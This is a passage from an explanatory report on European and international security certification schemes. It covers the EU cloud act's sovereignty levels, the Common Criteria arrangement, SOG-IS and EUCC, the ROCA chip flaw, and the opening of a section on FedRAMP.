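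Friendlier countries might not qualify easily either. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom before publishing them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers order companies to keep the ability to hand over data in readable form, and the Commission would have to decide whether that power conflicts with the second condition. If it interprets the condition strictly, it could end up recognising very few countries.

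### American companies and joint ventures

The company from Virginia with data centres in Frankfurt and Dublin could declare itself at level 1 through its Irish subsidiary, but levels 3 and 4 would be closed to it. Access to level 2 is less certain under the text, although Mondaq counts it as open to the big American providers. To reach level 2, the company would have to show an auditor that it had taken the measures necessary to ensure that the American government cannot reach customer data, even though an American court can order the parent company to produce that data.

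One auditor might accept encryption with customer-held keys as enough, and another might not. The sanctions test is just as awkward, because it requires that the parent be unable to impose American sanctions on its own subsidiary. If auditors read the wording literally, the act would close level 2 to American companies as well, shutting them out of far more than the top of the market. The Commission may settle this when it writes the audit rules, and both camps will lobby hard over them.

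A foreign provider might try to get round the ownership test by forming a joint venture with a European company. Thales, the French defence and electronics group, controls S3NS, a French company whose cloud runs on Google's technology. An auditor assessing such a company would trace its shareholders up to the ultimate owners, check who appoints the board and who can veto strategic decisions, and consider influence through "commercial links, financial links or other means". A European majority stake would not be enough if the American partner had such a veto.

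Suppose the American partner has a small stake and no veto. At level 3 the joint venture could use its partner's software if it blocked remote features that could disrupt the service, had the security-relevant code audited and kept a plan for switching to other software. It would then qualify unless total dependence on one supplier's software counts as influence through commercial links, which is harder to judge.

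It would fail at level 4, where the provider must show that no foreign company controls the design, maintenance or future development of the software, because Google controls how its own software develops. The 2023 draft of the EUCS was more lenient, since it left room for licensed American software at the top level. Very few providers could meet the new test today.

### The missing certificate

Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a certificate under an EU cloud scheme, and no such scheme exists. The European Commission wrote in June that work on the planned scheme, the EUCS, "will resume", without giving a date or saying which of the old drafts it would start from. A month earlier, its scrutiny board had asked for more detail on "implementation uncertainties for EUCS".

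The act could work for a while without the EUCS. Until that scheme is in force, national certificates count, such as those under France's SecNumCloud. Where a country has no national scheme, the provider must show that it meets the highest standards available. An auditor could also accept a certificate based on the 2024 European technical specification, which was developed from ENISA's draft.

But the stopgap brings back the patchwork of national schemes that the EUCS was meant to replace. Two providers at level 3 could hold certificates from national schemes with different requirements and evaluators, and every member state would have to treat the certificates as equal. A third provider could have no certificate because its country never set up a scheme.

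### The revised Cybersecurity Act

The January proposal dealt with suppliers rather than cloud customers. According to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026), it would have let the EU identify "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" and "high-risk suppliers", and shut them out of supply chains in 18 sectors, including energy and transport. The draft named no country, but it was widely understood to be about China.

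Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) reported that China objected to the plan at the World Trade Organization in June and called it discriminatory. Xinhua and Global Times are both Chinese state media. The cost estimate in Xinhua's headline comes from a study that a Dutch–Chinese business council commissioned, and it ranges from €290 million to €2.2 billion in the first year for Dutch companies.

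Opposition within Europe matters more. On 19 June the Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, told parliament that the government was concerned about the power to label whole countries as high-risk. He thought the criteria were too vague and the economic and geopolitical consequences could be far-reaching.

By the end of November the member states had dropped the power to designate countries, Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. The French trade paper Le Monde Informatique added that Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. Governments seem more willing to accept limits on particular companies than a list that names a country. That is a bad sign for level 3 of the cloud act, which depends on the Commission publishing a list of approved countries, because leaving a country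 off that list also singles it out, though less directly.

### Parliament, Council and the lobbies

The governments had asked for a cloud law of this kind. In December 2025 the Council called for common criteria for sovereign cloud services, including protection against the reach of foreign laws. The proposed criteria came out six months later, so the Council had agreed only that criteria should exist. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of Parliament were pushing in November 2026 to reduce dependence on foreign providers. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicted that the levels would be one of the main disputes when the two institutions negotiate the final text.

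Lobby groups have divided much as they did over the EUCS. According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several European organisations support the act, and most of those calling it discriminatory are from outside the EU. CCIA, a technology industry association, called it discriminatory on the day the proposal was published, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecoms operators, welcomes common sovereignty criteria but wants "ambitious but proportionate" requirements that do not duplicate other laws.

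Some people who want less dependence on American companies also criticize the act. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and the legal scholar Kristina Irion, argues that it will probably preserve the status quo. They object that the act treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk to be assessed case by case, and that the "public order" threshold leaves too much public buying outside the stricter levels.

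### Does the split remove the obstacle?

The best argument for separating ownership from security is that each camp could get most of what it wanted at home. France could assign its health records to level 3 and keep American-owned providers out. The Netherlands could put the same kind of records at level 2 and perhaps keep using those providers. Neither would have to persuade the other, and ENISA could finish the technical certificate without settling who may own a cloud company. Buyers could also judge security and control separately, which the 2023 draft had mixed on one scale.

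However, governments would have to argue about ownership again whenever the committee voted on the assessment method, a third country or an attempt to overrule a state. The Commission's power to correct assessments also extends to defence and national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states, and it seems unlikely that France or any other state would accept that part unchanged. The stakes are higher too, because level 1 would bind nearly every public body in the EU from the start, whereas the EUCS was voluntary unless another law required it.

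Divergent assessments would also limit where providers can sell. If France chooses level 3 for hospitals and the Netherlands chooses level 2, a provider recognised at level 2 can sell to hospitals in the Netherlands but not in France, although its certificate is valid in both. That would be better than the present situation, in which the requirements themselves differ from country to country, but it would fall well short of a single market.

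The trade-law problem now applies to the act. The act often refers to "public order" because the WTO's procurement agreement allows exceptions to protect it. That defence is plausible for a police database at level 3, but much weaker at level 1, where even a company that hosts a town library's catalogue must have an establishment in the EU.

On balance the split looks like an improvement, mainly because it gives France something in exchange for SecNumCloud. But France would be taking a risk if it let a purely technical EUCS replace SecNumCloud before levels 3 and 4 were law, and it loses nothing by waiting as long as national certificates stand in for the EUCS. The Commission will therefore probably not manage to adopt the EUCS before the Cloud and AI Development Act passes. If the act passes with those two levels intact and France still holds up the certificate, then the dispute was also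 about France keeping its own scheme, not only about ownership.

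## The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) avoided the dispute that blocked the EU's cloud scheme because it has no rules about who owns a supplier. Thirteen countries signed its main text in 2000, and by August 2025 it had 36 members. Its members have argued instead about how thoroughly foreign laboratories test products and how much of that testing other states should accept. In 2014 they lowered the limit on recognition for most certificates from EAL4 to EAL2.

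### Inside an evaluation

The vendor's security target lists a product's security features and sets the boundary of what the laboratory will test. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of failed evaluations, describes products that leave logins to a company's central directory. In the security target, the vendor assumes that the directory works, so the certificate does not cover how users prove who they are. A narrow boundary can make a certificate almost worthless. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the evaluation of Windows NT covered only workstations without disks, which were of little use except as terminals for another computer.

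The laboratory sets up the product following the vendor's manuals, runs its tests and looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. If a router's security target lists twelve combinations of encryption algorithms, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work. The vendor must then change the product or its claims, and the laboratory must repeat some of its work.

Some evaluation results are hard for anyone but the evaluator to check. For example, when a device correctly rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows only that the connection closed. Patel points out that a reviewer must rely partly on the evaluator's notes to learn why.

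The laboratory sends its full technical report to the national certification body, such as Germany's BSI, which reviews the work and decides whether to issue a certificate. The security target and a summary called the certification report are public, but the full report stays confidential. CCRA members have agreed to try to share information, though they need a company's written consent to pass on its commercial secrets. A foreign authority therefore usually accepts the certificate without seeing the full report.

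Evaluations take from several months to several years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel. Each certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration. Since June 2019, the CCRA has archived certificates after five years.

### What the seven levels add

Each evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a fixed package of work that builds on the level below. The counts come from the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List*, the CCRA's official register, as of mid-2025.

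| Level | What evaluators add | Certificates listed |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Test the finished product against its specification and check for publicly known weaknesses | 21 |
| EAL2 | Study an outline of the design, repeat some of the vendor's tests, and look for flaws that an attacker with basic skills could exploit | 253 |
| EAL3 | Check that the vendor's tests cover the security functions fully, and inspect the security of the development site | 97 |
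| EAL4 | Study the detailed design and a sample of the source code, and assume a somewhat stronger attacker | 383 |
| EAL5 | Study a more rigorous, partly formal description of the design, and assume a moderately strong attacker | 346 |
| EAL6 | Check the whole of the security-relevant source code against the design, and assume a highly capable attacker | 168 |
| EAL7 | Check a mathematical description of the design, and repeat all of the vendor's tests | 5 |

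Vendors can add individual requirements from a higher level, marked with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". The counts include these certificates. Another 473 certificates on the list have no EAL, mostly because the laboratory tested the product against a protection profile that sets its own assurance requirements.

Up to EAL3, evaluators work mainly from documents and the finished product. From EAL4 they also read source code, so the result depends more on their skill.

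### Protection profiles

An EAL lets the vendor choose which features to certify, but a protection profile removes much of that choice. If a profile requires network devices to store their own logs, a device with no log storage fails. A vendor writing its own security target could have left logging out.

Profiles differ in how closely a product must follow them. Under the loosest rule, "demonstrable" conformance, the vendor can solve the same security problem in its own way. Under "strict" conformance it must meet every requirement but may add others, and under "exact" conformance it may not add any. According to *As You Like It!*, an article by atsec, which runs evaluation laboratories, buyers need to be experts to interpret the looser certificates but can rely on an exact one without much expertise.

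*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that European profiles specify assurance levels that can be chosen to suit customers' needs, while American ones fix both the features and the assurance requirements. The US certification scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), has dropped EALs and requires exact conformance to an approved profile. Its profiles also prescribe tests for each requirement, so two laboratories evaluating similar routers run much the same tests.

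### From national criteria to the 2000 text

Before the Common Criteria, the American, Canadian and European governments each had their own criteria. Under the American Orange Book, a vendor needed a government sponsor before National Security Agency engineers would examine its product. The examination often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. In Europe, government laboratories examined products only at the highest levels, and vendors paid commercial laboratories to do the rest. In 1994 the United States, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined these criteria into one standard, and the European way of paying for evaluations prevailed.

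Under the *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (CCRA, 2000), members planned to accept each other's certificates from EAL1 to EAL4, so that a government could buy a product certified abroad "without the need for further evaluation". The members were all government bodies, but they could authorise private organisations to issue certificates.

The commitment was weak, which probably made the arrangement easier to sign. It is not legally binding, and the members agreed never to enforce it in court. Any member can leave by notifying the others in writing. If neither talks nor the management committee can settle a disagreement about a certificate, a member may stop recognising the certificates concerned. Admitting new members or changing the text requires every member's consent.

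### How members check one another

A country that wants to issue certificates must let experts from existing members watch its certification body handle a real evaluation, a procedure called shadow certification. The existing members must then agree unanimously to accept the new body. Members then assess each certification body at least every five years, although the 2000 text calls these assessments voluntary.

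These checks cover the certification bodies. Each body licenses and monitors the laboratories in its own country, and the other members rely on it to do that well. The text allows up to five years between assessments. *CC Statistics 2024*, a report by the Spanish laboratory jtsec, attributes 18% of the certificates issued from 2020 to 2024, or about 350, to the Dutch scheme. jtsec also calls the shortage of staff at certification bodies a major risk for the sector, though it develops software meant to ease their workload.

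### What a state may refuse

A member may decline to recognise a certificate when considering the product for a system that protects classified information, but only for that system. A defence ministry could therefore reject a foreign firewall certificate for its secret network, but the tax office in the same country should still accept it. The 2014 text kept this exception. Members can also make separate agreements, with stricter terms, for sensitive government systems.

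A second, much wider exception lets a member refuse any certificate if accepting it would conflict with national or international law or regulation. Governments write their own regulations, so one that wanted to keep foreign certificates out could easily create a conflict.

A government can use its purchasing rules to exclude a certified product without formally refusing to recognize the certificate. American agencies that buy products for national security systems need ones certified against NIAP's profiles. A router with a German EAL4 certificate based on the vendor's own security target has a valid certificate, but its maker cannot use it to sell to those agencies.

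NIAP recognizes foreign evaluations when the laboratory has tested against a profile that NIAP accepts. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports that the company completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, and that 52 of the products, including 33 from the Swedish scheme, are on NIAP's list of compliant products.

### The vendor chooses the laboratory

Anderson and Fuloria complain that competition among laboratories lets vendors look for lenient ones. They compare the laboratories with the companies that sell school-leaving exams in Britain, where schools choose the exams they think are easiest. By 2007 even the head of one of those companies admitted that falling standards were a problem.

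A laboratory can be lenient without being dishonest. Suppose two laboratories each charge €200,000 to evaluate a router. One asks a lot of questions and takes nine months, while the other takes six. If the router will earn its vendor €100,000 a month once certified, the vendor gains €300,000 by choosing the quicker laboratory, which is more than the whole fee. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) reports that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business because of them.

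Competition between vendors can also push the level down. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports an expert's view that a vendor has little reason to get a higher level than its rivals, and that American agencies could fairly easily evade the general rule that they should buy evaluated products.

As a safeguard, a public authority monitors the laboratory's evaluations, reads the full report and can refuse the certificate. There is some evidence that authorities challenge evaluations. Patel quotes the revision history of one published security target, which records that the vendor widened the boundary of the evaluation in response to the certifier's objections.

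The threat to withdraw a laboratory's licence is less convincing. As of 2012, Murdoch and his co-authors knew of no such case. Withdrawal would cast doubt on every certificate based on the laboratory's work, including those other countries have already accepted. It would also be disruptive because some companies evaluate many products. SGS Brightsight evaluated 81 of the 382 newly certified products that jtsec counted in 2024.

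Critics also point to serious flaws in certified products, and *sec-certs* (2023) notes that some of these products had high assurance levels. Patel's examples include ROCA, a weakness in how certain chips generated encryption keys. A missed flaw does not prove that a laboratory was lenient, since a strict one could have missed it too. Reviewing the certification body once every five years does little to show whether a laboratory was lenient with a particular product.

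### The 2012 vision statement

The United States wanted evaluations to give the same result in any laboratory. Under the 2000 text, it was supposed to accept a foreign EAL4 certificate even if the vendor had written its own security target and the evaluators had relied heavily on judgement. By 2012 the American scheme was already moving to exact conformance, and such certificates no longer fitted its rules. Prescribed tests also give a lenient laboratory less discretion, because a reviewer can check whether it ran each one.

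The management committee adopted much of this approach at a meeting in Paris on 17 September 2012. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), government agencies, vendors and laboratories would jointly write "collaborative protection profiles" (cPPs), and every member would recognise certificates based on them. Certificates for other products would be recognised only up to EAL2. All the members supported the new profiles, but two, whom the committee did not name, objected to the EAL2 limit. European countries whose laboratories specialised in higher levels had the most to lose, but that is not enough to identify the objectors.

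The evaluation laboratory atsec opposed the limit in *The Price to Pay* (2012), which argued that a government needing more than EAL2 for a product without a cPP could no longer share the cost with other countries. The vendor might have to repeat the evaluation under several national schemes, even if the governments' requirements were identical. The same would happen when a government wanted a feature that the cPP did not include, because the committee ruled out additions. New kinds of product would be affected most, since nobody would have written a profile for them yet. atsec sells evaluations, so it had an interest in this, but its argument about cost is sound.

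Eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, edited the new agreement. They went through 17 versions before all 26 members at the time agreed in principle in 2013, according to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, a report by the consultancy Corsec from that year's Common Criteria conference. The agreement took effect on 8 September 2014, but the BSI notes that renewals of older certificates could still follow the EAL4 rule until September 2017.

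The final text allows cPPs to include requirements up to EAL4. The 2012 plan had capped them at EAL2 unless the people writing a profile could show that different schemes could repeat the harder tests. The limit for everything else stayed at EAL2, so the two objectors did not get what they wanted.

### Who issues certificates and who accepts them

In August 2025, 18 of the 36 members issued certificates and the other 18 only accepted them, going by the membership announcements in the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* (2025). Belgium, Jordan, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus, the five countries that joined between December 2024 and August 2025, all did so as accepting members. They get a list of tested products without running their own scheme, and they can still refuse a certificate for classified systems. Their joining is little evidence that the members' tests have become more comparable.

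Two countries have stopped issuing certificates but still accept those of other members. The United Kingdom, which helped write the Common Criteria, stopped in 2019, and New Zealand stopped in 2021. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security, that British vendors and buyers had shown limited demand, and that running a scheme was no longer a good use of its resources.

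The members that do issue certificates work in very different ways. These are the six countries with the most certificates on the 2025 list:

| Country | Certificates listed | At EAL3 or above | No EAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 407 | 387 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 300 | 274 | 0 |
| Germany | 252 | 215 | 1 |
| United States | 186 | 0 | 186 |
| Japan | 146 | 0 | 97 |
| Canada | 139 | 6 | 102 |
| All 18 countries | 1,794 | 999 | 473 |

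France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 88% of the certificates at EAL3 or above. Smart cards and chips are the largest product category on the list, with 708 entries, and vendors usually certify them at the higher levels. European governments recognise one another's certificates for these products at higher levels under separate arrangements.

### Did recognition survive by asking less?

By atsec's count, the share of evaluations that used a protection profile rose from under 5% to over 70% in the ten years to 2017. It had already reached about half in 2012, so the 2014 text cannot account for all of the growth. jtsec puts the share at 85% in 2024.

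Most of those profiles are not collaborative protection profiles (cPPs). In 2024, vendors used the smart-card chip profile most, for 80 products, and it is not a cPP. They used the network device profile, which is a cPP, for 57 products, about 15% of the year's total. Neither jtsec nor the official register publishes a separate total for cPPs. Counting certificates without an EAL is a poor substitute, because many of them rest on national profiles, including several that South Korea wrote for its own market.

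Collaborative profiles are slow to write. Sweden and Germany put forward the basic requirements for a database profile in October 2016, and the finished version appeared in June 2020. The profile for dedicated security components, the parts of a device that store keys and other secrets, also took nearly four years. The group working on application software published a first document in April 2017 and was still asking for comments on a draft in June 2021. Until a profile is ready, products in its field are recognized only up to EAL2.

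Vendors kept certifying products after the change. jtsec's count of new certificates rose from 249 in 2014 to 470 in 2023, then fell to 382 in 2024. But the CCRA gives a French EAL5 smart card no more recognition abroad than an EAL2 one, and more than half of the certificates on the 2025 list are at EAL3 or above. The members preserved the agreement by narrowing what it recognizes, and in the sense used here, recognition at the higher levels stalled.

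Network devices are the main exception. A detailed profile with prescribed tests has given the United States a reason to accept evaluations it did not supervise, and the Swedish-certified products on NIAP's list suggest it does accept them. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria has since added exact conformance to the standard. Repeatable tests therefore seem able to restore recognition that members have given up, but only for product types that stay stable long enough to justify spending several years on a profile.

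## European recognition of high-assurance certificates: SOG-IS and the EUCC scheme

The worldwide arrangement stopped recognising most certificates above EAL2 in 2014, but a smaller group of European states kept accepting one another's certificates up to EAL4, and up to EAL7 for smart cards. Their agreement, SOG-IS, is older than the worldwide arrangement and is named after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security, a European Commission group that approved the first text in 1997. Eleven countries signed the version that took effect in March 1998, according to the BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*.

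### How a state earned recognition above EAL4

Under SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), members accepted each other's certificates from EAL1 to EAL4 for any product. Above EAL4, they accepted them only within a "technical domain", a type of product for which they had agreed on common testing methods.

The members got this far by checking one another's skill much more closely, while each kept the same rights to refuse a certificate as under the worldwide arrangement.

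A national certification body that wanted its smart-card certificates recognised at the higher levels first had to hold EAL4 status for more than a year and issue at least three recognised certificates. Experts from at least two other members then watched it handle real evaluations. The management committee could also send experts to inspect the country's laboratories and question their staff. It could choose a product and ask the applicant to attack it using the members' shared methods. If the experts already knew what a skilled laboratory would find, they could see what the applicant missed.

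That last test addresses the problem that a penetration test may find nothing either because the product is secure or because the tester is unskilled. The United States instead pushed for prescribed tests that leave little to evaluators' judgement. The European members accepted that high-level evaluation depends on "expert professional judgement" and tried to make sure their evaluators were skilled.

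When the 2010 text took effect, eight countries belonged to the agreement, but only France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom qualified to issue recognised smart-card certificates at the higher levels. Spain had applied to qualify. The others could rely on the four countries' work without having their own laboratories for these higher-level evaluations. The agreement excluded purely commercial certification bodies because its members thought recognition required trust between governments.

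### Why smart cards suited this approach

The smart-card domain covers devices whose security depends heavily on their hardware, including bank cards, digital tachograph cards, and the chips that check a computer's software as it starts. An attacker can usually obtain one of these devices and take their time attacking it, for example by measuring how much power the chip draws while it uses its secret key. Testing for such attacks requires expensive equipment and specialised staff. Few laboratories have both, so the members could get to know each one.

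The cards also change slowly enough for a list of known attacks to stay useful. Members had to use a common catalogue, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*, and a common method of scoring each attack. The score rises with the time, expertise, inside knowledge, sample cards and equipment the attack requires. To pass at the highest grade, a card must withstand every attack that scores below 31. Two laboratories using the same scoring method may still disagree about whether an attack took two weeks or five.

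Smart cards are built in layers, often by different companies: a chip, an operating system on the chip, and an application such as a passport on top. Under the shared rules for "composite" products, a laboratory evaluating the operating system can build on the earlier evaluation of the chip. The members agreed on a template for a shortened technical report that laboratories can pass to each other, so a French laboratory can evaluate software on a chip certified in Germany without repeating the chip's evaluation. Authorities usually share far less under the worldwide arrangement.

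The cost of certifying smart cards is easy to bear because banks and governments order them in large numbers and often insist on a certificate. A €500,000 evaluation would add five cents to the cost of each of ten million passports, but €500 to each of a thousand firewalls. According to ENISA's minutes of an October 2014 workshop, smart cards accounted for half of all certificates in some member states, at very high assurance levels. Participants said that elsewhere, business users and sectoral agencies showed little demand because certification cost too much.

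The success with smart cards did not spread far. The members later added a second domain for hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals, whose electronics sit inside a tamper-resistant casing. Routers, operating systems and databases stayed at EAL4. In 2014 only ten EU member states belonged to SOG-IS, and participants at the workshop heard that some of the others may have had no certification policy.

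### ROCA: a flaw that the laboratories missed

In October 2017 researchers disclosed a serious flaw, which they named ROCA, in certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. Attackers could work out a device's secret key from its public key, without physical access to the device. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys, Svenda et al., 2017) explains the flaw.

The flaw concerned RSA, a widely used encryption method. The device picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product, *N*. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *N*. Finding large primes takes a small chip a long time, so Infineon's software library used a shortcut. It built every prime in this form:

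*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is the product of the first so many primes, and the chip chose only *k* and *a* at random. The shortcut saves time because no number of this form is divisible by any of the primes that make up *M*, so the chip has fewer non-prime candidates to test. But it also leaves far fewer possible primes. In a 2,048-bit key, a common size, *p* has 1,024 bits and *M* has about 971, which leaves about 53 bits for *k*. The attacker guesses information about *a*, then uses a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith to recover the rest of the prime.

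Vulnerable keys were also easy to spot. If *p* and *q* both leave a power of 65537 as the remainder when divided by *M*, so does their product. Anyone could check a public key for this pattern in a fraction of a second, then spend money only on keys that had it. Breaking a 1,024-bit key took at most 97 days on a single processor core and cost less than $100. A 2,048-bit key took up to about 141 years of processor time, which an attacker could spread over many rented machines for $20,000 to $40,000. That price makes more sense for a key that signs software or official documents than for one that protects a single person's email.

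The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the electronic credentials on about 750,000 affected identity cards, which citizens used to log in to services and sign documents, until the holders updated their cards to a different kind of encryption.

The flawed library had been in devices certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. Infineon said that the BSI had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. Several things probably contributed to the miss. The chip's random number generator worked properly, and the flaw was in how the library used the numbers. Much of a smart-card evaluation concerns attackers who have the card in hand, whereas ROCA was a mathematical attack that needed only a public key. The BSI's certification reports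 from this period also routinely stated that the evaluation had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms.

Nemec and colleagues blamed secrecy as well. They found the weakness by studying the keys the chips produced, without access to the library's code. If Infineon had published its method, academics might have found the problem years earlier. Secrecy does make physical attacks harder, as manufacturers argue, but that does not justify hiding how a chip chooses its primes.

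ROCA shows that mutual recognition spreads mistakes along with good work. Card makers in several countries built on Infineon's chips because they could reuse the chips' evaluation, and their cards inherited the flaw. This does not show that European laboratories were careless or that their tests were inconsistent. If every laboratory relies on the same catalogue of attacks, an attack missing from the catalogue will be missing from all their tests.

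The certificates were of little help in the clean-up. Finding a flaw does not automatically cancel a Common Criteria certificate, and the worldwide register has no category for products with a known flaw. Buyers also could not easily look up which certified cards contained a given chip or library, because that information was spread across thousands of separate documents.

The *sec-certs* study of certified products with serious flaws tried to fix this by training software to match certificates with entries in the US government's vulnerability database. It also found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe flaws. This is some evidence that certification has value, though careful vendors may simply choose tougher requirements. *Chain of Trust* (2024), a related study by Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, mapped references among 5,394 certificates and found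 about a dozen components that at least a tenth of the certified products relied on. A flaw in one of these components could spread as ROCA did.

### From SOG-IS to the EUCC

The European Commission asked ENISA in 2019 to turn SOG-IS into a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act. ENISA's draft, *Cybersecurity Certification* (July 2020), presented the new scheme as a successor to the national schemes operating under the SOG-IS agreement. The Commission adopted it as the EUCC in January 2024, and it began operating on 27 February 2025.

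The EUCC still uses the Common Criteria, but it issues certificates at only two of the EU's three assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". A product's level depends on how strong an attacker the evaluators assume. EAL1 to EAL3 normally count as substantial, and high starts at EAL4. *EUCC certificates*, a list from the private certification body TrustCB, includes a Cisco server-management product and Huawei routers at substantial, both evaluated at EAL2 with a small addition, and smart-card software from the Dutch chip maker NXP at high.

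According to atsec, national schemes have not been allowed to issue new Common Criteria certificates since the start of March 2026. Vendors can convert a SOG-IS certificate into an EUCC one after an assessment against any new or changed requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Launches First Cybersecurity Certification for Digital Products*.

The EUCC regulation also requires a certificate holder to analyse the effect of any flaw found in the certified product and report to the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate. These rules would at least have led to a formal review of Infineon's certificates, but they would not have uncovered the weakness.

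### Why it passed where the cloud scheme did not

The EUCC has no ownership criteria, so companies from outside the EU can obtain its certificates at both levels. Samsung from South Korea and Cisco from the United States are among those with certificates. The register also includes equipment from Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision, Chinese companies that several Western governments restrict on security grounds. European governments can accept this because a certificate does not oblige them to buy the product or allow it in their telephone networks. In the cloud scheme, France and its allies wanted the certificate itself to settle such questions.

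France also had much less to lose than with SecNumCloud, because the EUCC replaced its Common Criteria scheme but kept the substance. France had helped write the SOG-IS methods, and the EUCC took over the group's procedures and documents, as Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, a copy of the regulation, confirms. According to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, France's ANSSI issued the first two certificates, one of them for a tachograph card made by Thales, a French company. Seventeen member states were already using the Common Criteria framework, so most governments were agreeing to keep doing what they already did.

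Even so, the EUCC took 57 months from the start of work to adoption. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which gives this figure, attributes the delay mainly to complicated approval procedures. It attributes the stall of the cloud scheme to "non-technical debates", such as where data must be kept. The Commission was proposing to change the approval procedures at the time, so it had a reason to stress their faults. But nearly five years is a long time for a scheme that had working laboratories, tested methods and no serious political opponent.

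### Private certifiers and the worldwide arrangement

SOG-IS kept certification under government control, but the EUCC also lets private companies issue certificates. ENISA reports that a private Spanish body issued one of the first certificates at the "substantial" assurance level. Private bodies can also issue certificates at the "high" level if the national authority authorises them, and atsec's certification body already has permission to do so for all but the hardest grade of testing.

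This should add capacity, which the older schemes lacked. It also revives Anderson's worry about competition, because a vendor can now shop for a certifier as well as a laboratory. As a safeguard, bodies that issue certificates at level high undergo peer assessment, but the regular reviews of national authorities were due to begin only in 2026, after the first certificates had been issued. It is too early to tell whether the private bodies are more lenient than the public ones.

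Outside the EU, the worldwide arrangement's EAL2 limit still applies, even to a smart card certified at level high, and recognition up to that limit is not automatic. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the country's certification body, says a private certifier needs a separate licence to put the worldwide arrangement's mark on a certificate. European certificates do reach the worldwide register, where the sec-certs database lists French EUCC certificates for a Samsung chip and a travel document. Britain, one of the four original smart-card certifiers, no longer issues certificates and is now outside the EU, so a new agreement would have to cover it.

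### Certificates so far

ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) reports that in 2025, 16 EUCC certificates were published, and 16 laboratories and eight certification bodies completed the formal steps to work under the scheme. By late November 2026, ENISA's register, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, had 134 entries, a few of which are protection profiles, not products.

The EUCC register grew by 118 entries in about eleven months. France, Germany and the Netherlands together had 959 certificates on the worldwide list in mid-2025, which covers roughly five years, or about 190 a year. The EUCC is adding certificates more slowly than the schemes it replaced. Part of the gap is probably due to vendors who rushed to get a national certificate before the deadline and will not need a new one for several years. If the register is still growing at well under 190 a year by the end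 of 2027, that explanation will look weak, and the scheme will probably have a capacity or demand problem.

Smart cards and related products still dominate EUCC certification. According to ENISA's list, when the register had 112 entries, about two-thirds of the newest 50 were chips, cards, travel documents or closely related products. The rest included electricity meter gateways, network equipment and file-erasing software. The EUCC extended an arrangement that covered part of the EU to all of it, but most of its certificates still go to products that European laboratories already knew how to test.

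## FedRAMP, the United States government's cloud authorisation programme

FedRAMP shares security assessments among the agencies of a single government. No agency has to trust a foreign laboratory or give up a national scheme, and Congress can make rules for all of them, yet the programme still stalled. By late 2024, according to FedRAMP (2025), some providers were waiting almost two years for a final decision, and only a little over 350 cloud services had been authorised in 13 years. Rivalry between countries cannot explain this, so FedRAMP helps to show which obstacles come with any shared certificate.

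### One assessment, many agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies in 2010 to use cloud services where feasible, and set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program in 2011. American law makes each agency responsible for the security of the systems it uses, including those that contractors run, so twenty agencies wanting the same email service could each have ended up assessing it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, runs the programme and calls its approach to assessments "do once, use many times".

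FedRAMP's requirements come from a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. There are controls for how staff log in, for example, and for how the provider records what they do. FedRAMP chose a set of controls for each of three impact levels (low, moderate and high), which reflect how much harm a failure could cause. The moderate set has more than 300 controls, and American rules on exporting AI chips have used the high set as a benchmark.

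A provider writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control, then hires an independent evaluator to test the service. The first agency to use the service reviews the results, and if the results are good enough, a senior official signs an "authority to operate", which accepts the remaining risk on that agency's behalf. A second agency can rely on the same documents, but its own official has to sign too.

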